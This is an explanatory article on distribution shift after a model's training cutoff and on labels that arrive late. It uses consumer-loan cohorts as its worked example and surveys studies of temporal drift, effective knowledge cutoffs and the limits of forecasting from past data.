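# Distribution shift after the training cutoff, and learning from consequences that arrive late

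## Training windows, cutoffs and late outcomes

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets using past examples. The examples come from a limited period, the training window, which ends on the cutoff date. The model is deployed, or used on new cases, after that date. This delay creates two problems. First, the world may change after the cutoff, so that new cases differ from the old ones in ways that matter. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the probabilities that govern the training data and those that govern the data in use. Second, some consequences of the examples may not have happened yet when collection stopped.

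Consumer lending has both difficulties, because a borrower can stop paying years after the lender grants the loan. For example, suppose a lender trains a model at the end of 2026 on the loans it made from 2016 to 2026. Each loan is one example. Its inputs, x, are the facts the lender had on the day of the application, such as income, debts and credit score. Its label, y, records whether the borrower defaulted within seven years, a period called the horizon. The lender plans to use the model from January 2027 to estimate new applicants' probability of default from their inputs.

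### The loan timeline

At the cutoff the lender has followed its oldest loans for almost eleven years and its newest for a few days.

| Year of the loan | Follow-up at the end of 2026 | Seven-year labels | Last label final in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | 7 years or more | complete | 2026 or earlier |
| 2020 | 6 to 7 years | incomplete | 2027 |
| 2021 | 5 to 6 years | incomplete | 2028 |
| 2022 | 4 to 5 years | incomplete | 2029 |
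| 2023 | 3 to 4 years | incomplete | 2030 |
| 2024 | 2 to 3 years | incomplete | 2031 |
| 2025 | 1 to 2 years | incomplete | 2032 |
| 2026 | under 1 year | incomplete | 2033 |
| 2027 onwards | none: the loan does not exist yet | none | 2034 onwards |

All the loans from one year form a cohort (lenders say "vintage"). *Drift or Immaturity?* (Yin, Amoaba and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that, with a cutoff T and a horizon H, every cohort that began after T − H is immature. Here T − H is the end of 2019, so seven of the eleven cohorts in the window are immature. Every loan the lender will score with the finished model belongs in the bottom row.

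Some labels in an immature cohort are already final. If a borrower from 2024 defaulted in 2025, or paid the whole loan back early, the label won't change. The outcome is still unknown for borrowers who are still paying. Statisticians call their loans censored, because observation ended before the outcome was known. If a lender records these loans as "no default", those are what Yin and colleagues call provisional labels.

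Suppose that 10 of every 100 loans default within seven years, 3 of them in the first two and a half years, and that borrowers don't change from year to year. At the end of 2026, the 2024 cohort will have a default rate of about 3%. Its maturity, the share of its eventual defaults that the lender has already seen, will be about 30%. A model fitted to these labels will rate recent borrowers as far safer than they are. Any trait that is more common among recent borrowers, such as applying through a phone app, will also look like a sign of safety.

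### Training and loss

Training means choosing the parameters so that the model's outputs fit the recorded labels. The loss is a number for how badly the output fits on one loan. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If the model puts the chance of default at 10%, the loss is about 0.11 when the borrower repays and about 2.3 when the borrower defaults. The computer adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over all n loans in the window,

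$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where f is the model and ℓ the loss. The online textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains that this average is a stand-in. What the user of a model cares about is the average over the whole population that the cases come from. For the lender that population is the borrowers of 2027 and after, and not one of them is in the sum.

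When the world changes after the cutoff, the pairs of x and y in the formula's sum no longer resemble the pairs to come. When outcomes arrive late, some of the y's in the sum are wrong or not yet final. Either problem can occur without the other. The labels of the 2024 cohort would still be incomplete even if borrowers always behaved as they did in 2016. If every default came within a week of the loan, the labels would be complete, but a recession in 2028 could still ruin the model's predictions.

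### Complete labels are old labels

The simplest remedy for late outcomes is to leave out the loans that are too young. *Gradient Boosting Survival Tree with Applications in Credit Scoring* (2019) used data through 2015 from Lending Club, a US online lender, and dropped all loans issued after 2013 because they had less than 24 months of follow-up. With a seven-year horizon, the same rule would leave the lender with the cohorts of 2016 to 2019. The newest borrower in the training data would have applied seven years before the first applicant the lender scores. By the end of 2029, the gap between that borrower and new applicants would be ten years.

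The simplest way to handle a changing world is to train on the most recent data. For a lender, borrowers of 2026 probably resemble those of 2027 more than borrowers of 2016 do. But the loans made in 2026 have about six months of follow-up on average, and almost none of their eventual defaults have happened yet. Each year the lender adds to the horizon makes its newest complete examples a year older.

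Keeping only the recent loans that already have a final outcome can badly distort the default rate. By the end of 2026, a loan from 2024 has a final outcome only if the borrower has defaulted or paid early, so this filter removes the largest group, borrowers who are paying on schedule. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) uses a published dataset that includes only resolved loans and has an undocumented end date. The paper does not identify the cause of the pattern it finds over time.

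In practice lenders often shorten the horizon. The FICO score, the best-known US credit score, ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind within 24 months, according to *Scoring and Modeling* (FDIC, 2024), a chapter of the US deposit insurer's manual for bank examiners. In *Comment* (2006), Gayler, a credit-scoring practitioner, puts the usual minimum at one year. Even with a horizon that short, the oldest data are commonly three years old when the model is first used, because the lender also needs time to gather enough applications and to build and install the model. The model is then commonly used for three more years, and occasionally for more than five. A two-year horizon would give the lender complete labels up to the end of 2024. It would also change what the model predicts, since a borrower who pays for four years and then defaults would count as good. Other methods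 keep the long horizon, include recent loans, and correct for defaults that haven't happened yet.

### What can shift

Three probabilities describe the lender's data. P(x) is the mix of applicants. P(y) is the share of loans that default. P(y|x), read "the probability of y given x", is the chance of default for a borrower with given inputs, and it is the relation that the model has to capture. The three are tied together: the overall default rate is the default rate of each kind of borrower, weighted by how common that kind is,

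$$P(y) = \sum_x P(y \mid x)\,P(x).$$

Suppose there are only two kinds of borrower, with strong and with weak credit scores. The numbers are again invented.

| | Share with weak scores | Default rate, strong | Default rate, weak | Default rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training window | 50% | 4% | 20% | 12% |
| P(x) shifts | 70% | 4% | 20% | 15.2% |
| P(y\|x) shifts | 50% | 6% | 30% | 18% |
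| P(y) shifts, each outcome group keeps its mix of scores | 54.5% | 8.8% | 36.7% | 24% |

A shift in P(x), or covariate shift, can start with the lender's own decisions. OCC's *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook from a US bank regulator, gives the example of a marketing campaign that brings in applicants from outside the bank's usual market. The shift can also be part of a wider change in the market. The Boston Fed's *Are Recently Issued Credit Card Accounts More Risky?* describes how new card accounts in 2021 and 2022 went to people with lower credit scores than just before the pandemic, a trend that later reversed. A model that is accurate for each kind of borrower stays accurate for each when the mix changes. The danger is that it may be wrong about kinds of applicants who were rare in the training window.

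A shift in P(y|x) does more harm, because the same inputs now call for a different answer. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) describes such a shift in the US subprime mortgage market between 1997 and 2006. As lenders sold more of their loans to investors, they had a growing incentive to pick borrowers who looked good on reported characteristics, even when unreported facts pointed the other way. Borrowers with the same reported characteristics therefore became riskier. The Federal Reserve (2024) provides a more recent example. Delinquency rates on car loans and credit cards rose across the credit score categories after 2021, even though the share of people with subprime scores had been falling.

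Many authors call this concept shift or concept drift. Dive into Deep Learning uses "concept shift" only for a change in what the label means, which also happens in lending. If the lender changes its definition of default from three missed payments to four, P(y|x) changes even though borrowers behave the same way.

*Credit card delinquencies are higher than in 2019*, from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, gives a clear example of a change in P(y), the share of outcomes. About 8% of the credit cards issued in 2016 had become delinquent after some four years, while the cards issued in 2021 reached 8% after just over two. The comparison is fair because it takes both cohorts at a stated age. It does not settle the cause, because the overall rate rises in every row of the invented table below the first. Textbooks reserve "label shift" for the bottom row, where P(y) changes but the mix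 of inputs within each outcome group, P(x|y), stays fixed. That assumption suits diagnosis, where the disease produces the symptoms, better than loans, where the application comes years before the default.

The kinds of shift also differ in how soon anyone can notice them. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) calls the time between a decision and its outcome the "blind period". During that period a lender can see a shift in P(x), because it already has the applications, but it needs outcomes to see a shift in P(y|x). In 2027, the lender could notice a new mix of applicants within weeks. Early defaults would give it some hint of a shift in P(y|x), but the full seven-year outcomes for the 2027 cohort arrive only in 2034.

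### Random and time-ordered splits

A model can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones, so developers hold some examples out of training and measure the loss on those. How they choose these test examples determines what the test can detect. In a random split, the lender shuffles all its loans from 2016 to 2026 and sets aside, say, a fifth, so the training and test data both include loans from every year. The test measures how well the model does on new borrowers from years covered in training, and no change after 2026 can affect the result.

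In a time-ordered split, every test loan is later than every training loan. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) splits about 1.35 million loans this way, training on those issued before 2010 and testing separately on each year from 2010 to 2018. This comes much closer to deployment. *TabReD* (2024), a collection of test datasets from industry, calls such splits standard industry practice where data may drift, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions "out-of-time" testing alongside ordinary testing. Researchers have often lacked the dates needed for such a split. *TabReD* found them in only 15 of 53 existing datasets in which time might matter.

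Cai and Ye (2025) point out in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* that when developers use a time-ordered split and hold back the end of the window to choose between versions of a model, the model trains without the data closest to deployment. The lender can refit on the whole window afterwards, but then it hasn't tested quite the same model it uses.

Late outcomes make fair testing even harder. A backtest makes predictions as if at a past date and scores them against what happened next, so it may use only what people knew on that date. Suppose the lender wants to test its seven-year model on the loans of 2019, the latest cohort with complete labels. It may train only on what was known at the end of 2018, when the only loans with complete seven-year labels were from 2011 or earlier. Its training window begins in 2016, so no loan in the window had a complete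 label by then. The loans of 2016 to 2018 were all made before the test loans, but if the lender trains on them with today's labels, it uses defaults from as late as 2025, which nobody knew about in 2018.

### Observed, inferred or only predicted

To say that a model has "learned" about a consequence can mean at least three different things, with very different evidence behind them.

A consequence counts as observed only if it happened before the cutoff, somebody recorded it, and the record changed the model's parameters. For example, a borrower takes out a loan in 2021 and defaults in 2023. The loan is labelled a default, the training loss is high if the model predicted a low risk, and training changes the parameters. If the collections department never reports the default to the modelling team, it has no effect on the model.

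A lender can estimate how its 2024 loans will perform in their sixth year by looking at older loans. The 2016 to 2019 cohorts show when defaults occurred, and if the 2024 cohort follows the same curve, the lender can work out roughly how many are still to come. Banks call this vintage analysis, and the OCC handbook identifies its main weakness as the assumption that new cohorts will perform like old ones. The lender can also estimate losses from the rates at which balances move from each stage of delinquency to the next. In the handbook's worked example, 3.42% of up-to-date balances become 30 days late, 42.58% of those reach 60 days, 67.12% of those reach 90, and 72.12% of those reach 120 days, when the bank writes the debt off. Multiplying the four rates gives an expected loss of 0.70% on balances that are up to date today. Each rate comes from balances that took that one step in the same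 few months, so the bank doesn't have to follow any account from the first missed payment to the write-off.

A consequence is merely predicted when a person or model has given it a probability but no evidence of the outcome has been used in training. Suppose the finished model gives an applicant in March 2027 an 8% chance of defaulting by March 2034. Even if the estimate is excellent, the loan's outcome has not influenced the model's parameters. It can do so only if the lender trains again after the borrower defaults, pays off the loan or reaches the seven-year mark.

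The border between inference and prediction is not sharp, since a default rate inferred for the 2024 cohort is also a statement about the future. They differ in how much of the path from case to consequence has been measured, and in whether the result then changes the model. Refused applicants are a hard case because they never got the loan and so will never have a repayment record. The FDIC manual describes how modellers fill this gap with "reject inferencing", which means making assumptions about how these applicants would have paid. The older cases that would support such an inference, in which refused applicants got the money anyway, are mostly missing.

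## How much accuracy is lost after the cutoff

A single time-ordered split measures accuracy at only one gap between training and testing. To see how accuracy changes over time, researchers train a series of models with different cutoffs and test each one on every period. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) recommends testing every combination because results vary so much between periods that a single pair of training and test periods can mislead. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) call the resulting grid of scores a temporal drift matrix. Each row is a model and each column is a test period. The diagonal shows how each model scores on new cases from its own period, the cells to the right show its scores on later periods, and the cells to the left show its scores on earlier ones.

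Here is a small matrix for a lender, with invented losses (lower is better).

| | Tested on 2019 | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2019 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Trained on 2021 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Trained on 2023 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Going by the top row alone, the 2019 model aged badly by 2021 and then partly recovered. But 2021 was a hard year for any model. Even the one trained on that year's loans has a loss of 0.38. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, deal with this by calculating the excess loss,

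$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t),$$

where L(s,t) is the loss in year t of a model trained on year s. The second term belongs to a model that had data from the test year itself. If 2021 brought many defaults that nothing in an application could have foretold, they raise both terms and cancel out. The 2019 model's excess loss is 0.42 − 0.38 = 0.04 in 2021 and 0.36 − 0.28 = 0.08 in 2023. Its disadvantage doubled while its raw score improved.

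The subtraction is fair only if the two models differ only in the year of their data, so they need the same design and the same number of examples. It also needs labelled examples from year t, so when outcomes are delayed, excess loss can be calculated only after they arrive.

Whether an old model appears to have lost accuracy depends on what it is compared with. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, used the records of over 1.6 million people to predict 242 outcomes, such as a new diagnosis or an abnormal lab result, over the following three months. For each outcome and year, they trained one model on the previous year and one on the current year, then tested both on the current year. They also ran the more common check, comparing the old model's score in its own year with its score a year later. The common check flagged 72 cases,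 but in 35 of them the newer model had no real advantage, so the drop may have been noise. It also missed 61 cases where the newer model was clearly better. One was predicting colonoscopies in 2020, when the 2019 model scored higher than it had in 2019 but the 2020 model scored higher still.

### Web text and language models

Thomas and colleagues applied excess loss to language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from huge collections of text. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, an archive of repeated copies of the public web. The team used three training collections filtered from Common Crawl in different ways: FineWeb-Edu (2013 to 2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013 to 2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013 to 2024). In all three, documents grew longer and easier to compress, and the mix of topics and of parts of speech moved further from the 2013 mix almost every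 year.

They also turned documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, and tracked the average embedding for each year. Over the decade, the average within a single collection moved about as far as the distance in 2013 between the averages of DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, two collections made by filtering the web in different ways.

To find out whether this drift harms a model, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate model on each year of each collection. Every model had 411 million parameters and learned from 8.2 billion tokens, which is small by current standards. Excess loss, meaning how much worse a model did on a year's text than the model trained on that year, was lowest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the gap widened. When two models from different years were tested on each other's text, the earlier model had the larger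 excess loss. Deployed models are in the earlier model's position, because they are always used after their training data was collected. A plausible reason for the difference is that a crawl from 2023 still contains plenty of old pages, while a crawl from 2015 can't contain people, products and events that did not exist yet.

The years in these experiments are crawl years, though, and a page may be much older than its crawl. A change in what Common Crawl collects therefore looks the same as a change in what people write. In all three collections, topics changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl began adding pages within two links of the million most popular sites. The number of distinct websites doubled that year in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two. Subtracting L(t,t) removes the difficulty of the test year, but it doesn't separate the two kinds of change, because a model trained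 on the 2016 crawl is at a disadvantage on the 2018 crawl whether the web or the crawler changed.

Two other possible causes, quality filtering and AI-written text, explain less of the drift. The quality scores used for filtering stayed nearly level in FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, so the filters probably did not cause it. The amount of AI-written text rose steeply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the drift had begun years earlier, so AI text can at most have sped it up. The experiments are good evidence that a year's worth of web data goes stale, but they do not show how much of the staleness comes from changes in the world and how much from changes in the crawler.

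### Scores that rise and fall with the date of the test

Thomas and colleagues then tested two finished OpenAI models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, on two tasks with dated examples. The first was answering questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020 (the StreamingQA dataset), and the second was identifying the paper a hidden citation refers to in articles from 2012 to 2025 (SCIDOCA). Both models did better on more recent news and worse on more recent citations.

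Neither trend isolates the effect of ageing. The newest article in StreamingQA appeared years before OpenAI released these models, so the whole rise is across articles that predate them. The tasks themselves may also have become easier or harder, and there is no same-year model whose score could be subtracted to correct for this. In the citation task, the model chooses among the papers that the article cites. If newer articles have longer reference lists, the choice gets harder every year for any model, old or new.

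In both tasks, however, scores from nearby years were similar, so the most recent score was the best guide to the next. Thomas and colleagues confirmed this with 19 versions of open models on 12 datasets, including ones from medicine, law, finance, patents and computer security. When they used last year's score to predict this year's, the average error was 2.0 percentage points. It was 3.1 points when they used the mean of all earlier years, which is roughly what a standard benchmark score represents. A forecasting model called Chronos-2 reduced the error only to 1.9 points.

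These errors are small enough that most users could tolerate them. The gap is wider on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. Predictions from the previous month's score were off by 8.5 points, and predictions from the historical mean were off by 15.5. The previous month's score was still the better predictor when Thomas and colleagues kept only problems published after each model's cutoff.

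Old scores can also favour the wrong model. When the task was to sort scientific papers into subjects by title, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest historical mean for all 11 test years, but a version of Qwen3 32B was the best of the 19 models in ten of them.

### Accurate models have more to lose

Holzinger and Colletti compared how different kinds of neural network decay after their training cutoff. They trained each model on all the data up to its cutoff and defined decay as its average score in its own period minus its average score in later periods. One of their datasets, Yearbook, contains about 38,000 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, which the models had to classify as male or female. Convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patterns, scored about 92.8% in their own period and 79.0% on later years, a loss of almost 14 points. A small multilayer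 perceptron, which takes the image as a flat list of pixels, scored 69.3% in its own period and lost only 7.1 points.

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the details that make a model accurate in its own time, such as hairstyles, are the first to lose their meaning. They may be right, but they overstate how firmly the figures support this. Guessing scores about 50% on this task, so the perceptron had little accuracy to lose. It lost 37% of its lead over guessing, while the convolutional networks lost about 32% of theirs and were still about 17 points more accurate on the later years. A steep decline is no reason to choose a weaker model unless the model will stay in use for decades. At the largest time gaps, every model on Yearbook fell close to guessing.

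A second dataset, of Amazon reviews written between 2014 and 2023, shows the same pattern. The task was to predict each review's star rating. Recurrent networks, which process a review word by word, had the smallest errors on reviews from their training period, but their errors grew fastest afterwards. Their error on later reviews was about 0.82, still slightly below the roughly 0.84 of a simpler network that ignores word order.

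On the third dataset, which sorts scientific papers into seven subjects, the kind of network hardly mattered. Every kind trained on the data scored 97% to 98% on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and lost about 3 points on later years. But these text models all took their inputs from RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, so a classifier with a nominal cutoff in 2005 relied on a component built 14 years later. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* advises against this kind of overlap, and without it the losses might have been larger.

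Holzinger and Colletti's definition of decay also doesn't adjust for how hard each test year was. Anyone with their data could correct for this using the diagonal cells of their matrices, although their later models also had more training data.

*A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) found that, on social media posts, pretraining a model on recent text did not make up for old labelled examples. Training on labelled posts from the test period improved the recognition of names by an average of 3.5% for models whose pretraining text covered that period and 3.8% for models whose pretraining text did not. For classifying posts by topic, the gains were 2.0% and 0.6%.

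### Large drops and small ones

Much of this work builds on *Wild-Time*, a collection of tests by Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) with five datasets and six tasks. For each task, they trained models on the earlier years and tested them on the later ones. They tried ordinary training and 12 other methods, most of them from research on making models robust to change. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except for predicting death in hospital, which is scored by AUC.

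| Task | Ordinary training, earlier years | Ordinary training, later years | Best other method, later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, from yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 84.3 |
| Land use, from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 | 66.4 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
| News category, from headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Subject of a paper, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.4 |

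Yao and colleagues give the average drop as 20%. The average calculated from their table is lower, at 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting scores. On five tasks, at least one method beat ordinary training on the later years, by between 1 and 5 points, but no method did so consistently. EWC, a technique that limits how far new training can move old parameters, did best on readmissions and paper subjects but scored 10 points below ordinary training on satellite images. The 5-point gain on deaths in hospital is smaller than the 9-point spread between repeated runs of ordinary training.

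Yao and colleagues included only datasets on which accuracy fell substantially, so their average drop doesn't show how much accuracy usually falls. Ji and colleagues chose outcomes by how common they were, so their results are better evidence of how often models become outdated. In 1,010 comparisons of a year-old model with a current one, the older model was measurably worse in only 98 (9.7%). Of those, 62 were in 2020, when the pandemic changed who went to the doctor and for what.

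Of the 36 cases from before 2020, 32 involved lab tests, and some of these came from changes in record-keeping. Between 2017 and 2018, for instance, many laboratories switched to a new formula for estimating kidney function and began recording the results under a different code. A model trained to predict a low result under the old code would be scored as wrong even when the patient had a low result, because that result was recorded under the new code. When Ji and colleagues merged the codes into one outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models both scored an AUC of about 0.91 in 2018.

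Ji and colleagues also searched for groups of patients whom the older model served worse, and found one in 93.0% of the comparisons. This result is much weaker than it sounds, because two models trained on different data will always disagree about some people, and the search could use the outcome itself to define the group. It is a fair warning that a steady average can hide patients for whom the model got worse, but it doesn't mean that 93% of models need replacing.

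Models can keep performing well for more than a year. *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2022) simulated many deployment dates in five sources of medical data. One was a US cancer registry with patients from 1975 to 2013, where the task was to predict five-year survival. For colon cancer, performance was relatively stable as the models aged, whether they had trained on the whole history or only on the latest four years. Predictions of death from COVID-19 in national data also changed fairly smoothly from March 2020 to May 2022.

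The big jumps in model performance on the registry data coincided with changes to the form. Fields describing how far a tumour had spread were added in 1983, replaced in 1988 and removed in 2003. For lung cancer, AUC rose sharply when the fields were added and fell when they were removed. Models trained on the whole history performed better after the 2003 change than models trained on recent years, probably because they could rely on older fields. If a hospital's model suddenly fails, it may help to check for software changes before looking for changes in the patients.

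Zhou and colleagues also found that the models' ranking reversed over time, which does not happen in the Yearbook averages. For colon cancer, more flexible models beat plain logistic regression for about the first four years after the cutoff and then fell behind it. In the COVID-19 data, their lead lasted about seven months. The simulated deployment dates in the cancer study seem to ignore the five-year wait for labels, so a real model from 1990 would have had older data and may have lost more accuracy than the simulated one.

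### When the right answer changes overnight

A new statute changes the correct answer to a legal question on a fixed day. Until the end of 2024, a German tenant had to object to an eviction notice in a signed letter. Since January 1, 2025, an email has been enough. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 115 such questions, each of which depends on an amendment from after November 1, 2024. They tested two language models with earlier cutoffs, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on these questions.

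Without outside sources, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40% of cases and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 24%. Many of the questions have two possible answers, so random guessing would have done better, as one would expect if the models applied the old law to questions where the new law reverses the result. Neither model gave fully correct legal reasoning for any question. When Prior and colleagues supplied the text of the law in force on the date of the events, both models reached the right outcome 83% to 87% of the time.

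The cutoff accounts for only part of the gap between those two sets of figures. Without sources, three other models got only 35% to 50% of outcomes right on questions about older law, even though that law was old enough to be in their training data. The instructions also told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided, and the test without sources provided none. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined to answer 22 of the 115 questions. Every question also concerns a rule that changed, so the results show how a model does on amended law, while most law stays the same from one year to the next.

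### Stated and effective cutoffs

All these measurements assume that the cutoff is known. The lender can look it up in a database. A language model's developer usually states a date, but the model's knowledge may thin out well before then, because people go on writing about an event for years. Suppose that a quarter of all that will ever be written about a typical event appears within six months. Then a model whose data end in December has at most a quarter of the eventual coverage of a typical event since June. The last months before the cutoff are like the lender's newest loans, in that the model has some data on them but most of the information has yet to arrive.

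Some of the best evidence comes from *LibEvoBench* (2026), which tests how well models write code for successive versions of software libraries. Scores on functions that change between versions fell by 4.8 points across releases before a model's cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it, while scores on unchanged functions stayed flat. The paper attributes the decline to how much code using each version had accumulated by the time of training, and the flat scores on unchanged functions make that explanation convincing.

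Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date up to which a model knows a given source. They estimated it by testing models on successive versions of the same documents. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) explains the measure and repeats it on five more models. Researchers calculate the model's perplexity on each month's version. Perplexity is based on the model's average loss per token and is low when the text is close to what the model learned. The month with the lowest perplexity is the effective cutoff. Cheng and colleagues found that it often differed drastically from the cutoff date the developer gave, and that one model can have different effective cutoffs for different sources.

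Another approach is to ask questions about dated events and find when scores fall. *LLMLagBench* (2025) did this for many models and compared the results with the developer's stated cutoff and the date each model gave when asked. Where it lists two measured dates for a model, scores dropped in two steps.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | September 2023, March 2024 |
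| Command A | July 2024 | June 2024 | February 2023, April 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |

In these four cases the final drop comes one to three months before the developer's stated cutoff, but an earlier drop comes seven months to nearly two years before it. In newer work, measured and stated cutoffs sometimes agree closely and sometimes differ greatly. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 facts about the US economy, such as monthly inflation and share prices. They placed the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above the midpoint between its 2015–2020 level and guessing. GPT-5's measured cutoff matched its stated one, September 2024. Llama 3.3 70B fell to guessing after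 mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023. Few texts repeat details such as month-end share prices, so the same model may well know the main news of 2022.

A model's own reports of what it knows can't replace measuring its accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B marked facts as known up to early 2023, well past the date at which its accuracy collapsed. GPT-5 underestimated its knowledge, correctly answering 61% of the facts it had marked as unknown.

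The effective cutoff is perhaps better described as a gradual decline than as a single date. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) ask 200 financial questions for each month and fit a three-part line to a model's scores: a high plateau, a decline and a low plateau. They report the months when the decline begins and ends. One developer they cite publishes two dates for the same model, February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the end of the training data.

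*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that a model's knowledge can also extend up to a few months past its stated cutoff. It notes that developers don't publish cutoff dates for the purpose of separating training data from test data. If a model's parameters stay fixed after release, only the release date is a safe upper limit on its knowledge.

This uncertainty matters when testing a model on past events, because the model may remember the answers. The usual check is to compare its scores on questions from before and after the cutoff, and to treat a drop as a sign of memorisation. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this comparison is uninformative. Four leading models showed the same drop on questions that were all settled after their cutoffs, so they cannot have memorised the answers. A model knows more about the months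 around its cutoff than about later ones, and its predictions get worse with distance. Zhang and Stadie prove that no test that only records scores on past questions can distinguish memory from this recency effect or from real skill. To do that, a researcher needs either comparable questions that the model can't have seen or a reliable cutoff date.

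## What past data can and cannot say about a changing future

At the cutoff, a developer has none of the later outcomes and must train on the data collected so far. A short proof shows that no method can determine the future from that data alone.

### Two worlds with the same past

Two possible worlds have the same probabilities for every application, loan and default up to the end of 2026, but differ from 2027 on. In world A, borrowers who apply through the phone app keep repaying as before, and the lender should approve them. In world B, they start to default so often that the lender should refuse them. The wrong policy costs the lender an amount c in either world.

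Training is a calculation whose inputs are the data from the window and perhaps some random numbers, such as those that set the order of the examples. These inputs follow the same probabilities in both worlds, so training produces each possible model with the same probability in both. The chance that the finished model approves app users, q, is therefore also the same. The expected cost of error is (1 − q)c in world A and qc in world B. These add up to c whatever q is, so in at least one of the worlds the lender must expect to lose c/2 or more. More data from the window or a better algorithm can change q, but not the sum.

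Choosing which data to collect doesn't help either. *ExpEvolve* (2026) proves the same bound for an agent that runs its own experiments in one environment and then has to perform in another. If both worlds give the same results in the first environment, the agent's first experiment has the same probabilities in both, so its second does too, and so does each one after that.

Some changes after the cutoff can't be detected from new inputs alone. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme case, in which all cats become dogs overnight and all dogs become cats while the pictures stay the same. Someone who saw only the pictures could not tell. *Learning to Test* (2026) proves a similar result about statistical tests for instability in conditions where nobody has observed the system's behaviour. If such a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time when the system is stable in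 those conditions, it detects real instability there at most 5% of the time.

A lender in 2027 that has only new applications can't estimate its model's new accuracy without assuming what kind of shift has occurred, according to *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). In the invented example, borrowers with strong and weak credit scores defaulted at rates of 4% and 20% in the training window. Suppose the share with weak scores then rises from 50% to 54.5%. The lender can't tell from the scores alone which kind of shift caused the rise. If only the mix of applicants has changed, the overall default rate will be 12.7%. If the share of defaulters has changed, but the mix of scores among defaulters and among non-defaulters has not, it will be 24%.

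So every forecast rests on some assumption, stated or not, that links the time before the cutoff to the time after it. That doesn't make forecasting hopeless, because the argument shows only that world B is possible and gives no reason to think it as likely as world A. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) makes a similar point about the theorems in its title, a group of impossibility results that some people take to mean that no learning algorithm is better justified than any other. The paper accepts that no algorithm can learn everything from data alone. But many standard algorithms also need the user to supply a model, meaning a set of assumptions, and it is reasonable to ask only that they do as well as possible given that model.

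### What a limit on drift buys

One useful assumption is a limit on how fast the distribution can change. Suppose the lender wants to know what share of its applicants currently use the phone app. The share is about half, the lender gets n = 100 applications a month, and the share never moves by more than δ = 0.01, or one percentage point, from one month to the next. The lender learns this with each application, so no outcomes arrive late in this example.

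The lender averages the last k months. If the share has been rising by δ every month, last month's figure is current, the one before is too low by δ, the one before that by 2δ, and so on. On average they are too low by δ(k − 1)/2. Chance adds a second error. For a yes-or-no fact that is true half the time, the standard deviation σ of a single case is 0.5, and for an average of nk cases it is σ/√(nk). The total error is therefore about

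$$\frac{\delta(k-1)}{2} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{nk}}.$$

In percentage points, this comes to:

| Months averaged | Error from drift | Error from chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 5.5 | 1.4 | 6.9 |

The best window is three months, with an error of about 3.9 points. Using a full year of data gives a larger error than using a single month. The best window length k is close to (σ/(δ√n))^(2/3), so slower drift allows a longer window. If the share could move by only a tenth of a point a month, which is ten times slower, the best window would be about 14 months and the error would fall only by about half, to 2.0 points.

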